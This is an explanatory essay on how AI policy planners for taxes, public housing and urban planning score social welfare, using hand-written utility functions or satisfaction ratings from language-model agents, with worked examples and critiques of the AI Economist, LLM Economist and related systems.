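# Defining social welfare through the utility functions of simulated agents

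## How a policy AI comes to be scored by simulated people

Some AI researchers build systems that choose public policies, such as income tax rates, for a simulated society. They need a score to compare policies, and they usually use the welfare of the simulated inhabitants. They calculate that welfare from formulas they wrote, or from satisfaction ratings that a language model gives on the inhabitants' behalf.

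A policy AI, or planner, chooses the policy. A simulated agent is a program that stands in for a person and responds to the policy. Simulated welfare is the resulting score, which is distinct from real wellbeing, meaning how well actual people's lives go.

### The loop

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built such a system for income tax. At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate (the share of each additional coin earned that goes to tax) for each of seven income brackets. The agents see the rates and choose whether to gather wood and stone, trade, build houses for coins, or do nothing. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and splits the revenue equally among all agents. Throughout, it tracks each agent's utility, a number that rises with the money the agent holds and falls with the labour it has done, and combines these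 numbers into one total for the society. The planner's reward is the change in that total.

The planner and the agents both improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earned more reward. Each agent's reward is the change in its own utility. Over a billion steps of training, the agents adjust to the taxes while the planner adjusts to the agents. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop with language models as both planner and workers. In one version, the workers also report whether they are satisfied.

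An invented economy with two workers is small enough to solve by hand. One worker earns 10 coins an hour and the other earns 20. Each worker's utility is the money they end up with minus the square of the hours they work, so each extra hour of work lowers utility by more than the one before. The planner taxes both workers' earnings at the same flat rate and splits the revenue equally between them. Each worker treats that payment as fixed and chooses the hours that maximize their own utility. Those hours equal half the number of coins they keep after tax from an hour's work.

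At a 20% tax rate, for instance, the first worker keeps 8 coins an hour and works 4 hours, and the second keeps 16 and works 8. They earn 40 and 160 coins, pay 8 and 32 in tax, and each get 20 back. The first worker ends up with 52 coins, and subtracting 16 for effort leaves a utility of 36. The second ends up with 148 coins, and subtracting 64 leaves 84.

| Tax rate | Hours worked (10-coin worker, 20-coin worker) | Utility of the 10-coin worker | Utility of the 20-coin worker | Sum |
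|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5, 10 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 20% | 4, 8 | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| 40% | 3, 6 | 39 | 66 | 105 |
| 60% | 2, 4 | 34 | 46 | 80 |

If the planner's reward is the plain sum of the workers' utilities, the planner will learn to charge no tax. Taxation moves money to the poorer worker, but in this economy a coin adds the same utility for either worker, so moving it doesn't raise the sum. Higher tax rates lower the sum, because both workers cut their hours.

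### Why researchers simulate

Because a country has one tax code at a time, nobody observes how the same people would have worked in the same year under a different one. Economists call this missing comparison the counterfactual. A large experiment could supply it, but governments can rarely assign tax rates to citizens at random, and doing so would raise ethical questions, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Mathematical theory doesn't need an experiment, but it has to simplify the economy. By their account, theorists who follow taxpayers over time have concrete results only for economies that last two steps. A simulation can test another tax schedule with some computing time and without taxing real people.

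Long records of past taxes and incomes also exist, and an obvious method is to fit a statistical model to them and use it to predict the effect of a new tax. The best-known argument against this method is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Such a model describes the rules by which people and firms decide how much to work, spend and invest. People adopt those rules because they suit current conditions, including government policy. When the policy changes, the rules change too, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the new policy's effects, however well it forecast under the old one.

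Lucas calculated how large the error could be for an investment tax credit, which lowers the price firms pay for new machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax changes on investment by treating each change as permanent. But a government that wants to lift a weak economy offers the credit for a limited time, and a firm that expects it to lapse has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% a year and machines that wear out at 15% a year. Switching on a credit that firms know to be short-lived then raises the stock of machines they want by about seven times as much as a permanent one would. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. He also assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. He expected a more realistic delay to lower the ratio somewhat, but probably not enough to remove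 the problem.

Lucas's remedy was to model how behaviour depends on policy. Simulations with learning agents try to do this directly. The planner changes the tax schedule, the agents learn again, and the researchers see what the agents now do. Zheng and colleagues therefore state that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique. This seems right about the agents' decision rules, which change with the tax. But it doesn't cover what the agents want or what their world allows them to do, both of which stay as the designers wrote them. If real taxpayers want other things, the agents will adapt in ways that real taxpayers would not. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against applying their conclusions to any specific real economy.

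### Three meanings of "utility"

Economists have used the word "utility" in several senses, which the philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames for a good deal of confusion. In much of economic theory, utility summarises a person's choices. One option has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it, so saying that she maximises her utility means only that she follows her preferences. But when economists judge whether a policy is good, they use the same word for a person's wellbeing, or how well her life goes.

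Many economists connect the two by assuming that a thing is better for a person exactly when she prefers it, because they think either that a good life consists in having one's preferences satisfied or that people prefer what is good for them. Broome regards this as a substantive claim that is easy to miss when "utility" is used in both senses, and he would like philosophers to stop using the word for wellbeing.

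Suppose a nurse picks the night shift over the day shift. If utility only summarizes her choices, the night shift has higher utility for her, but that doesn't mean she will get what she wanted or be better off. She may have picked it because she had heard the nights were quiet. If they aren't, her choice didn't satisfy the preference behind it. If they are, but the broken sleep slowly ruins her health, her life goes worse even though her preference was satisfied.

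For a simulated agent these gaps close, because the same number represents its choices, its wants and its welfare. In the version of the AI Economist where the planner's reward is a weighted sum of utilities, the agent's utility is the reward that shapes its behaviour, so it summarises the agent's choices as far as the training succeeds. It is also the only thing the agent has that resembles a want, so a higher value means that the agent has more of what it wants. The planner's score counts that value as the agent's welfare. There is nothing else about the agent to check the number against, whereas the nurse could be wrong about the night shift, or harmed by it, because there is more to her than the number that describes her choices.

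### The terms of welfare economics

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into a single score for society. Economists write it as W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), where u₁ is the first person's utility and so on. If W adds the utilities, the function is utilitarian. In the two-worker economy, this utilitarian function gives 120 at a tax rate of 20%. Some designers use incomes instead of utilities.

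Ordinal utility only ranks options. The 10-coin worker ranks the 40% rate first, then 20%, then 60%, then no tax, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent that ranking just as well as 39, 36, 34 and 25 do. Cardinal utility also shows how much better one option is than another. If the worker's numbers are cardinal, moving from no tax to 20% (a gain of 11) benefits that worker more than moving from 20% to 40% (a gain of 3). The ratio of the two gains is then meaningful, although the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary.

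Economists commonly derive cardinal utilities from choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between 60 coins for certain and a coin toss that pays either nothing or 200, they place the utility of 60 coins halfway between the utility of nothing and the utility of 200. In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes with approval, the economist Kenneth Arrow warned that these numbers are convenient for describing behaviour under risk but have no special ethical standing. Using them to decide how to divide income would let people's taste for gambling determine the division.

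A designer who uses a sum of utilities as a policy AI's reward must also assume that a point for one person is worth a point for another, because each person's scale has its own unit. Doubling every utility of the 10-coin worker doesn't change that worker's choices, but the sum is then highest at the 20% tax rate, at 156 against 150 with no tax. Arrow held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts his view with that of the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a planner ranking whole states of society may be justified in using more than ordinal preferences, and may even have to. The extra information could be comparable measurements of welfare, or facts about what people are able to do and be.

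The Pareto principle avoids them. It holds that society is better off if a change makes someone better off and no one worse off. Cutting the tax rate from 60% to 40% raises the utility of both workers, so it is an improvement under this principle. A further cut from 40% to 20% helps the richer worker and hurts the poorer one, so the principle doesn't rank those two rates.

Welfarism is the view that only individual wellbeing matters in judging a policy. If a tax office could secretly read private letters to catch evaders without affecting anyone's wellbeing, a welfarist would consider that policy no better or worse than leaving the letters sealed. Welfarists can still value privacy and freedom, but only for how they contribute to wellbeing. They can also give priority to the worst off.

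### The five choices a designer makes

Someone who wants to train a policy AI in this way has to settle five things before the training starts.

1. What exists in the simulated world. The agents of Zheng and colleagues live on a grid with wood, stone, coins, houses, a market and water that they cannot cross, and the only thing the planner can do with tax revenue is to pay it back in equal shares.
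2. What the agents care about. In that world they care about money and labour. In one version of their simulation, Karten and colleagues also subtract a penalty when a worker is dissatisfied.
3. How strongly they care. Zheng and colleagues fix the effort of each action, so that building a house costs an agent ten times as much labour as moving does, and they also fix how quickly extra money loses its value to an agent.
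4. Whose utility counts for how much. The multiplier on an agent's utility is its welfare weight. Both teams set it in inverse proportion to income, so an agent with half the income of another counts twice as much.
5. How the values combine. The planner's score can be a weighted sum, or it can be the utility of whoever is worst off. Zheng and colleagues also try a score that leaves utility out and multiplies the total income of the society by a measure of how equally the agents share it.

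The last two choices can change the winning policy even if the agents stay the same. In the two-worker economy, a plain sum of utilities ranks the 0% rate highest. Counting the 10-coin worker twice, which is equivalent to doubling that worker's utilities, makes 20% the best of the four rates. If the score is the utility of the worse-off worker, the planner will choose 40%.

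## Utility written as an equation

The AI Economist set the pattern for policy AIs that learn from simulated agents. Zheng and colleagues released the first version in April 2020, revised it in 2021 and published it in *Science Advances* in 2022. Later systems have reused its simulated world, the form of its utility function and its ways of scoring a planner.

### The world and the equation

The main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, runs on a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four agents and 40 by 40 for ten. Certain squares produce wood and stone at random, and agents collect the materials by stepping onto them. One unit of each makes a house, which pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Less skilled builders can sell their wood and stone to more skilled ones for up to 10 coins a unit. Every agent starts with no coins, and a run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

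Nobody in the simulation lives in the houses or buys them. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues explain the coins as payment from a wider economy that they don't model, and skill as the value of an agent's houses in that outside market.

An agent's utility at any moment is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L

where C is the number of coins the agent holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. The parameter η (the Greek letter eta) sets how fast extra coins lose their value to the agent. Economists call the money part isoelastic utility. Zheng and colleagues set η at 0.23. Moving one square or gathering a resource adds 0.21 to L, a trade adds 0.05 and building a house adds 2.1. Every agent has this same function, with the same η and the same labour costs. The agents differ in their skills and in where they start.

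The least skilled builder earns 10 coins a house. Ignoring the effort of collecting materials, the labour of building each house lowers the agent's utility by 2.1. The income from the first house raises utility by 7.6, but once the agent holds 100 coins, the income from another house adds only 3.4. At 1,000 coins it adds 2.04, slightly less than the labour subtracts, so the agent is better off standing still.

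A tax makes the agent stop building sooner. Suppose the agent holds 100 coins, shares the world with three others and faces a 60% tax rate on its next 10 coins. It keeps 4 of them and gets back another 1.5 as its quarter of the revenue. Those 5.5 coins would add 1.9 to its utility, so it stops building.

The researchers chose the agents' skills and the labour each action requires so that agents need a strategy to earn well and trained agents' incomes roughly follow the 2018 US distribution. They give no reason for setting η to 0.23. The match with American incomes is weak evidence about how American workers weigh money against effort, because simulated agents with higher skills and a stronger dislike of work could earn the same incomes.

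### What η decides

Suppose a planner takes 10 coins from an agent with 100 and gives them to an agent with 10, and neither agent changes how much it works. The effect on their utilities depends on η. (At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use the natural logarithm of C instead.)

| η | Gain to the poorer agent | Loss to the richer agent | Gain divided by loss | Coins the poorer agent must receive for the sum not to fall |
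|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.23 | 5.39 | 3.51 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0011 | 45 | 0.1 |

At η = 0, the transfer doesn't change the planner's sum of utilities. At η = 0.23, it raises the sum, and would still do so if a third of the coins were lost in the transfer. At η = 1, it would do so even if nearly nine tenths were lost. Redistribution normally causes such losses because taxed agents work less. So a designer who chooses η is also deciding how much income to give up for a more equal division.

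The parameter η also affects how much agents work. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra coin they earn. With the utility function above, a worker who has no other income and can choose any amount of work has an elasticity of (1−η)/η. At η = 0.23 that is about 3.3, so a small tax makes the worker earn a good deal less. At η = 1 it is zero, because the tax lowers the reward for an hour's work but also leaves the worker poorer, which makes each coin more valuable, and the two effects cancel. Lowering η therefore makes redistribution less valuable and taxes more damaging, and both changes favour lower taxes.

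For the isoelastic formula, Zheng and colleagues cite Kenneth Arrow's essays on risk-bearing, where η describes a person's attitude to gambles. Someone with an η of 0.23 would value a coin toss between nothing and 200 coins at about 81 coins. The person in the earlier example, who valued that toss at 60, would have an η of about 0.42. Arrow had warned against this use of risk attitudes in 1951. The AI Economist can't justify it by measurement either, since nobody estimated 0.23 from real gambles for the paper.

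In the experiments, the value of redistribution depends on other choices as well as η. When the planner's reward is a sum of utilities, welfare weights that favour poorer agents increase that value. When the reward is total income times equality, η is not in the formula and affects the reward only indirectly, through its effect on the agents' work.

### Training in stages

Training the planner and the agents together is difficult because each changes the problem the other has to solve. When the planner tries a new tax, work that used to pay well may no longer be worth the effort. Early in training, an agent that acts at random also loses utility, because most actions require labour and few earn coins, so it may learn to do nothing.

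Zheng and colleagues deal with this by making the task easy at first. In the first phase, which lasts 50 million steps, the agents learn without taxes, and the utility they lose by working starts small and rises to its full level. The second phase adds taxes and lasts a billion steps. The researchers cap tax rates at 10% at the start of this phase and raise the cap to 100% over 27 million steps. They also give the planner a bonus for choosing at random, which they reduce over time. The agents therefore learn to respond to many different tax schedules before the planner focuses on raising welfare.

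All agents share a single neural network, but they behave differently because each one's skill, position and possessions are inputs to the network. Zheng and colleagues show in the published version that the planner's score swings widely early in the second phase, even with the staged training.

How well this training succeeds is hard to verify. In the first version, the researchers acknowledge that they can't compute the equilibrium of such a complex world, a state in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. They can see that the agents behave sensibly and stably, but can't confirm that this is the best the agents could do.

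### A check against tax theory

Economists already have a well-known answer to the question of how to set income taxes, which Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. The Saez formula gives the best marginal tax rate at an income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z))

G(z) is the average welfare weight of the people who earn more than z, on a scale where the average over everyone is 1. The term a(z) compares how much income people earn around z with how many people earn more, and e(z) is the elasticity of income. A higher tax rate at z collects money from everyone above z, and society gains from this if their weight is low. But people who earn about z work less, and the resulting loss is larger if there are many of them or they respond strongly.

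If G is 0.25 and a is 2, the best rate is 48% with an elasticity of 0.4, 30% with an elasticity of 0.87, and 11% with an elasticity of 3.

Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy where the formula should be right. One hundred agents with hourly wages from 1.24 to 159.1 each choose their hours once, and no agent's choice affects another's. Their utility is income after tax minus 0.0005 times hours to the power of 3.5. Unlike in the isoelastic function, an extra coin is worth the same to everyone, as in the two-worker economy, so the case for redistribution comes entirely from the welfare weights. The exponent also sets the elasticity at 1/(3.5 − 1), or 0.4.

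The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, with no statistically significant difference in welfare between the two. Welfare was clearly lower with no tax or with a version of the 2018 US federal schedule. The planner reached a known answer without any tax theory built in, which is good evidence that the training works. The result doesn't support the choice of utility function, because the formula and the planner's training both assumed it.

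### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

The formula's guarantee no longer holds in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade and live through ten tax years. With four agents, the planner's taxes beat the Saez tax by over 8% on the weighted sum of utilities and by over 12% on equality times productivity (the society's total income). With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The tax schedule learned in the four-agent world does not seem to resemble any that governments use. Its rates are highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low just below and just above that range. The most skilled agent passed 46% more to the others through taxes than under the other tax systems, and the least skilled earned 9% more from trade. Zheng and colleagues write that the worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

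The planner's gains over the Saez tax depend partly on how well that tax was tuned. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers estimated the elasticity from the agents' incomes, and the planner's advantage on equality times productivity was 16%. In the later version, they searched for the elasticity that made the Saez tax perform best, and the advantage was 12%. Other settings also changed, so the better tuning may not account for the whole difference. The planner also trained directly on the score used for the comparison, whereas the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum for a single period. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of weights amounts to treating utility as linear in money.

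*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds two conditions to any claim that the planner's taxes are better. The claim depends on the chosen social welfare function, and it assumes that agents can respond only through the actions in the simulation. In Gather-Trade-Build, for example, they can't hide income from the planner or move somewhere with lower taxes.

#### Why the best elasticity was so high

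Agents trained under a range of flat taxes changed their total income with an elasticity of about 0.87. Yet in a search over assumed elasticities, the Saez tax produced the most welfare at a value of around 3, which implies much lower tax rates than 0.87 does.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to trade. In the four-agent world, only the best builder earns enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are far below the bracket. The Saez formula assumes that each person responds to tax independently, so it leaves out this harm. Assuming a high elasticity lowers the formula's rates, which offsets some of the harm.

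The explanation fits the behaviour they observed, but they don't measure how much of the gap it accounts for. The simple worker described earlier also had an elasticity of about 3.3, but that worker has unlimited time and nobody to trade with, so the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the elasticity follows from design choices such as η, the labour costs and the layout of the grid, whereas economists studying a real country have to estimate it from what taxpayers do.

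#### Tax gaming

The high-earning agents learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. They alternated between years of high and low income, which moved more of their earnings into brackets with low rates.

An invented schedule shows how an agent can save tax by varying its income from year to year. Suppose there's no tax on the first 40 coins, 50% on income from 40 to 160 and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 110 in total. If it earns 40 in one year and 260 in the next, it pays only 70. Zheng and colleagues didn't see this behaviour under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven income increases the total tax. In the published version, they distinguish it from tax evasion because the agents report everything they earn.

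"The AI Economist" presents tax gaming as a sign that its simulation captures features of real economies, and wealthy taxpayers do time their income to lower their tax. But the utility function makes this unusually easy. It counts labour as a running total, so building 20 houses in one year takes exactly as much effort as building 10 in each of two years. The agents also have no rent or food to pay for in a year with little income. Tax gaming would probably be less common if long hours were more tiring or agents had living costs.

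### Do people behave like this?

In the Brookings Institution's *Can AI model economic choices?*, Alex Engler doubts that such agents can stand in for people. He calls them "preternaturally rational" because they balance money and leisure in a way that no human would. He points out that human players of a similar game often scored lower utility than the agents. He also thinks that gathering wood and stone is too simple an economy to produce realistic behaviour. A useful simulated economy would need markets for jobs, housing, education, child care and much else, and would take an enormous amount of time to build.

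Engler still sees promise in the agents, more than in the AI planner. Think tanks and government offices already test tax proposals by running real tax records through the proposed rules and adding a few estimates of how people will react. That works reasonably well for small reforms. For a large reform there is little past behaviour to go on, and he thinks learning agents might eventually fill the gap. They could also expose loopholes in a proposed tax as they search for ways to gain an advantage.

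Zheng and colleagues defend rational agents as a benchmark, arguing that rationality is a good assumption when the stakes are high and people face the same situation repeatedly, and that taxation meets both conditions. Their argument seems to fit a business owner with an accountant better than someone deciding whether to take an extra shift, who may not know their marginal tax rate.

Agents that behaved more like people would create a new problem for the welfare score. An agent that overlooked the tax on its overtime, for example, would work more than the amount that maximises its utility. The designer would then have to decide whether to judge the agent's welfare by its utility function or by what it chose, which is the same question that the nurse's night shift raised. The question doesn't arise with fully rational agents, because they always choose what maximises their utility.

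The researchers give similar reasons for their own warning about real economies. In the published version, they write that Gather-Trade-Build lacks the full range of opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face, and that its agents don't have the same mix of attributes as a real population. They add that defining how realistic a simulation must be before it can support policy will take work across several disciplines. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues also say they had not yet modeled agents who care about one another.

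### How later systems write utility

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, keep the four-agent world but change the planner. Since the planner can't observe how skilled each agent is, they train a network to infer such hidden traits from the agents' past behaviour. A second model uses those traits to predict how the society will respond to a new tax, and the planner trains on these predictions as well as in the simulation. Its taxes produced more equality than those of a planner without these tools, and about as much total income. The agents still gain utility from income and lose it through labour, and the researchers still judge the taxes by equality times productivity.

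Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, replace the grid with a model closer to textbook economics. Households choose their working hours and how much to save, while several governments compete for capital that flows towards lower taxes. In each period a household's utility is

u = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) − h^(1+γ)/(1+γ)

where c is what it consumes and h is the hours it works. The parameter θ has the same role as η. Money now counts when the household spends it, and no longer when it merely holds it. Because γ is above zero, each extra hour in a period also costs more than the last, so cramming work into a single period is no longer free.

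Guo and colleagues describe this utility as the household's "happiness", but they leave it out of the governments' reward. Each government maximises the logarithm of total output multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that they apply to income and wealth. In tests with two competing societies, their training method lowered inequality by about 5% and raised output by 4.1% compared with a standard method. Longer hours could reduce a household's utility even while output rose and inequality fell.

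Systems that use language models as agents vary in how much of the equation they keep. Karten and colleagues keep isoelastic utility in one of their scenarios. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) drops the utility function altogether. A language model plays each of 50 households for 120 simulated months, working from a short description of a person and some facts about the economy. One household is Adam Mills, a 58-year-old in San Antonio who delivers newspapers, expects to earn $567.18 this month and has $13,072.25 in savings. The model reads prices and tax rates in the prompt and returns two numbers between 0 and 1 for his willingness to work and the share of his money he'll spend on essential goods. Another language model sets the taxes. It is told to build the society it considers best and is given past figures for equality and productivity.

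Wang and colleagues rank the results by equality times productivity. This is a welfare calculation, because it sets how much income a more equal society is worth, even though they present their method as a way to design taxes without contentious welfare calculations. Their planner scored higher in the long run than the Saez tax, the US schedule and no tax.

One of their other results conflicts with the AI Economist. In Gather-Trade-Build, productivity was always highest without taxes, because agents kept everything they earned. Among the language-model households, it was lowest without taxes, and unemployment rose above 10%. Wang and colleagues measure productivity by average wealth, and their economy has prices, wages and interest rates that the grid lacks, which may explain some of the difference. It's hard to explain the difference further. In Gather-Trade-Build, a researcher can investigate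 why an agent stopped working by comparing the utility it would gain from more coins with the utility it would lose by working for them. This isn't possible for Adam Mills, because a language model generates his willingness to work and the simulation doesn't measure whether a tax change has left him better off.

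## Satisfaction reported by language-model agents

When a language model plays a simulated person such as Adam Mills, a researcher can add a question to the prompt asking whether a tax change has left him better off. The model answers for him with a rating or a yes or no. The researcher can use that answer in place of a utility function or add it to one.

Asking language-model agents how satisfied they are saves the designer from writing equations for a noisy street, a long commute or resentment at a tax bill. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe such things, so their answers often sound plausible. But a critic can't look up the standard a language model uses to judge satisfaction, as they can look up the utility parameter η in the AI Economist.

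### Workers with opinions about tax

In the LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues fit a curve to incomes from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey and draw each worker's skill from that curve. Skill works as a wage rate and stays the same throughout a run, so a worker decides only how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week.

Each worker also gets a persona, which a language model writes from statistics about the US population. Karten and colleagues use statistics for one trait at a time, so the simulated population may have the right numbers of retirees and graduates but the wrong number of retired graduates.

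Each published persona includes an opinion about tax. To a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week, higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". A 45-year-old teacher thinks the wealthy should pay more. A 55-year-old civil engineer accepts taxes as long as the money visibly improves roads, schools and hospitals.

In one version of the simulation, the workers have isoelastic utility and nothing else. In the other, the language model also decides whether each worker is satisfied, and utility becomes

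u = v − (1 − s)·φ

where v is the utility from income and working hours that the first version also uses. The verdict s is 1 for a satisfied worker and 0 for a dissatisfied one, so dissatisfaction costs the worker φ. Karten and colleagues set φ so that a "one-bracket misalignment" halves a worker's utility, which presumably means a tax rate one bracket away from what the persona would accept. They report that language models chose the value.

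In a published example, an entrepreneur earns about $180,000. The model reasons that his income falls in the 32% bracket, so he keeps 68% of the next dollar, above a target of 65%. It estimates that he pays about 22% of his income in tax overall, below a threshold of 25%. Government spending still feels inefficient to him, but the tax burden is acceptable, and the model concludes that he is satisfied.

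Neither the 65% nor the 25% appears in the published persona, so a language model probably supplied them. They make a gradual change in the entrepreneur's rate produce a sudden drop in his utility. If the planner raised the rate from 32% to 35%, the entrepreneur would have less money but no penalty. At 36% he would miss his target and could lose half his utility, although the last percentage point costs him at most $1,800 a year.

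The verdict also depends on the model reading the tax schedule correctly. Under the 2024 US schedule, a single person earning $180,000 is in the 24% bracket, and the 32% bracket starts at about $192,000. The planner may have raised the rate, or the model may have made a mistake. The formula has no check for such a mistake, so it would affect the welfare score.

A deeper problem is that some of what the workers care about doesn't exist in the simulation. The government spends nothing, because it returns all the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The entrepreneur's complaint about inefficient spending and the engineer's demand for better roads therefore concern things that no tax schedule can change. The model has to make up details about them, and those details can affect the workers' welfare.

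The verdict can also differ from wellbeing. The teacher might be dissatisfied with a tax cut for the rich because she finds it unfair, even if it doesn't affect her life. Including her verdict in a welfare score treats a political opinion as part of how well her life goes. For the entrepreneur, the score counts the tax twice, because the tax has already lowered v by reducing his income.

### What the planner achieved

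The planner and the workers learn only through the text of their prompts, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Karten and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning. The planner's prompt lists the best tax rates so far with the welfare they produced, and includes an instruction to try other rates before settling on the best. The planner can then move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. A worker's prompt can be more direct, as in one example stating that working less lowered the worker's utility, so it should increase its hours. With hints like this, the hours probably depend more on the utility score than on the persona.

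The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, for 100 workers and the planner. A run lasts 3,000 steps, and the planner changes the taxes every 128 steps. The length of this tax year matters because the workers need about 120 steps to adjust to new rates. The planner reached 62% of the best welfare possible in the simulation with 8-step years and 90% with 128-step years, and longer years didn't help.

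In the version with satisfaction verdicts, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the 2024 US federal schedule, and a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez" produced 114% more. They couldn't estimate a single elasticity for the seven tax brackets, so they found the "Saez" schedule by trying changes to the planner's solution and keeping the best. In the version with three brackets and isoelastic utility alone, they could use the Saez formula, and the resulting schedule also produced more welfare than the planner's.

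In the paper's comparisons, the planner produces lower welfare than Saez solutions, although the September 2025 abstract claims that it improves on them. The comparisons do support Karten and colleagues' other, more modest claim that the planner comes within 10% to 35% of the Saez result.

The size of φ makes the 93% gain in welfare hard to interpret. If the penalty has halved a worker's utility, that utility doubles when the worker becomes satisfied. If this happened to every worker, welfare would rise by 100% without anyone earning more or working less. For one worker that Karten and colleagues show, the penalty lowers utility by about 30,000 at the start and by almost nothing at the end. Some of the gain therefore comes from workers becoming satisfied, but the total alone isn't enough to tell how much.

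#### Letting the workers vote

In another experiment, the workers elect the planner at the end of each tax year. The candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. One candidate promises lower taxes on middle incomes and slightly higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, reasoning that this will please company founders without turning teachers against it.

With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner. Their utilities stayed around $8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a textbook "tyranny of the masses" that nobody programmed. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good schedule won and drifted when a poor one did.

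The three-worker run shows that language models can produce majority exploitation, but it is weak evidence of how often real voters would. Textbooks and news reports describe the same pattern, so a model could repeat it from its training text. The run also shows a weakness in using satisfaction to guide policy, since two satisfied workers can keep a harmful planner in office.

### Asking about homes and neighbourhoods

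Housing gives a language model something more concrete to judge than a tax rate. *SRAP-Agent* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates 51 people applying for 28 public rental homes. The policy sets the number of queues, who can join each one, which homes each queue offers and whether vulnerable applicants go first. The applicants compare homes, post messages and sometimes mislead each other. One applicant, Max, publicly praises a community he doesn't want so that his rivals will apply there.

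GPT-3.5 plays each applicant and rates the homes. The designers add a second score from their own table, which gives points for features such as a lift or the direction the home faces. Each applicant decides how much these features matter, and poorer applicants put more weight on price. Social welfare is the sum of both scores over the homes that applicants choose. This sum measures how good the homes look from their descriptions, because applicants rate them without having lived in them.

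Ji and colleagues search for a better policy with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best policies from a pool, combines them in pairs and makes random changes. Running the full simulation for every candidate would take too long, so they predict each policy's score with a statistical model trained on earlier runs. The score mixes satisfaction with measures of fairness, and it rose by about 20% over 50 rounds of search.

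The gain over existing policies was much smaller. The policy the search found for satisfaction scored 427.6 on social welfare, against 420.1 for the best of three policies modelled on real ones. Its results varied by about 12.7 either way, so the difference could be due to chance. An algorithm that simply matched people to homes to maximise welfare reached 485.9, but it produced 511 pairs in which the larger family got the smaller home, compared with about 222 under the policy from the search.

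#### A list of needs

*Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (Zhou, Lin and Li, 2024) simulates 1,000 residents in each of two Beijing communities, where a planner decides what to build on 42 plots. The language model, playing each resident, names the three to five kinds of place that the resident needs most, such as a clinic or a school. The program, rather than the model, then calculates satisfaction as the share of those kinds of place found within 500 metres of the resident's home. A resident who needs a clinic, a park and a school but has only the first two nearby scores two thirds.

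A language-model planner drafts the plan, and other planner agents revise it after discussing it with the residents. These discussions raised average satisfaction from 0.735 to 0.784 in one community and from 0.756 to 0.784 in the other. Plans by human professionals scored 0.692 and 0.750 respectively. The simulated planners had an advantage in this comparison because they could consult the residents whose needs determined the score.

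This method is easier to check than a rating. Anyone can measure the distances again, and the model's output can't change whether a clinic 600 metres away counts as close enough. The model still generates the list of needs, which tends to follow directly from the profile, so older people living alone want a clinic nearby and workers want offices nearby. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated residents may not resemble real ones.

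#### A score for a whole day

In *LiPUP-MA*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) let simulated residents try out the plan before judging it. The 2026 version of their system simulates 300 residents for a day in one district of Beijing and one of Berlin. After each trip, a resident comments on the place it left, the place it reached and the journey between them. A planner reads these comments, looks at maps and changes the land use of some plots. The residents then live another day under the new plan.

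In one case, workers near a row of industrial plots in Beijing said the area was useful but lacked shade, places for a short break and everyday services. The planner turned three of the plots into a park, a recreation area and offices. The comments seem to help the planner choose the right places, since its plans were worse when Ni and colleagues attached the comments to the wrong places.

At the end of each simulated day, a language model reads the resident's profile, movements and comments and gives a score from 1 to 5. Ni and colleagues also use Zhou and colleagues' method, with distances measured along roads, to calculate how many of the residents' stated needs the plan meets nearby.

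| District | Needs met, original plan | Needs met, after three rounds | Score for the day, original plan | Score for the day, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daxing, Beijing | 37% | 80% | 2.57 | 2.69 |
| Adlershof, Berlin | 27% | 60% | 2.57 | 3.12 |

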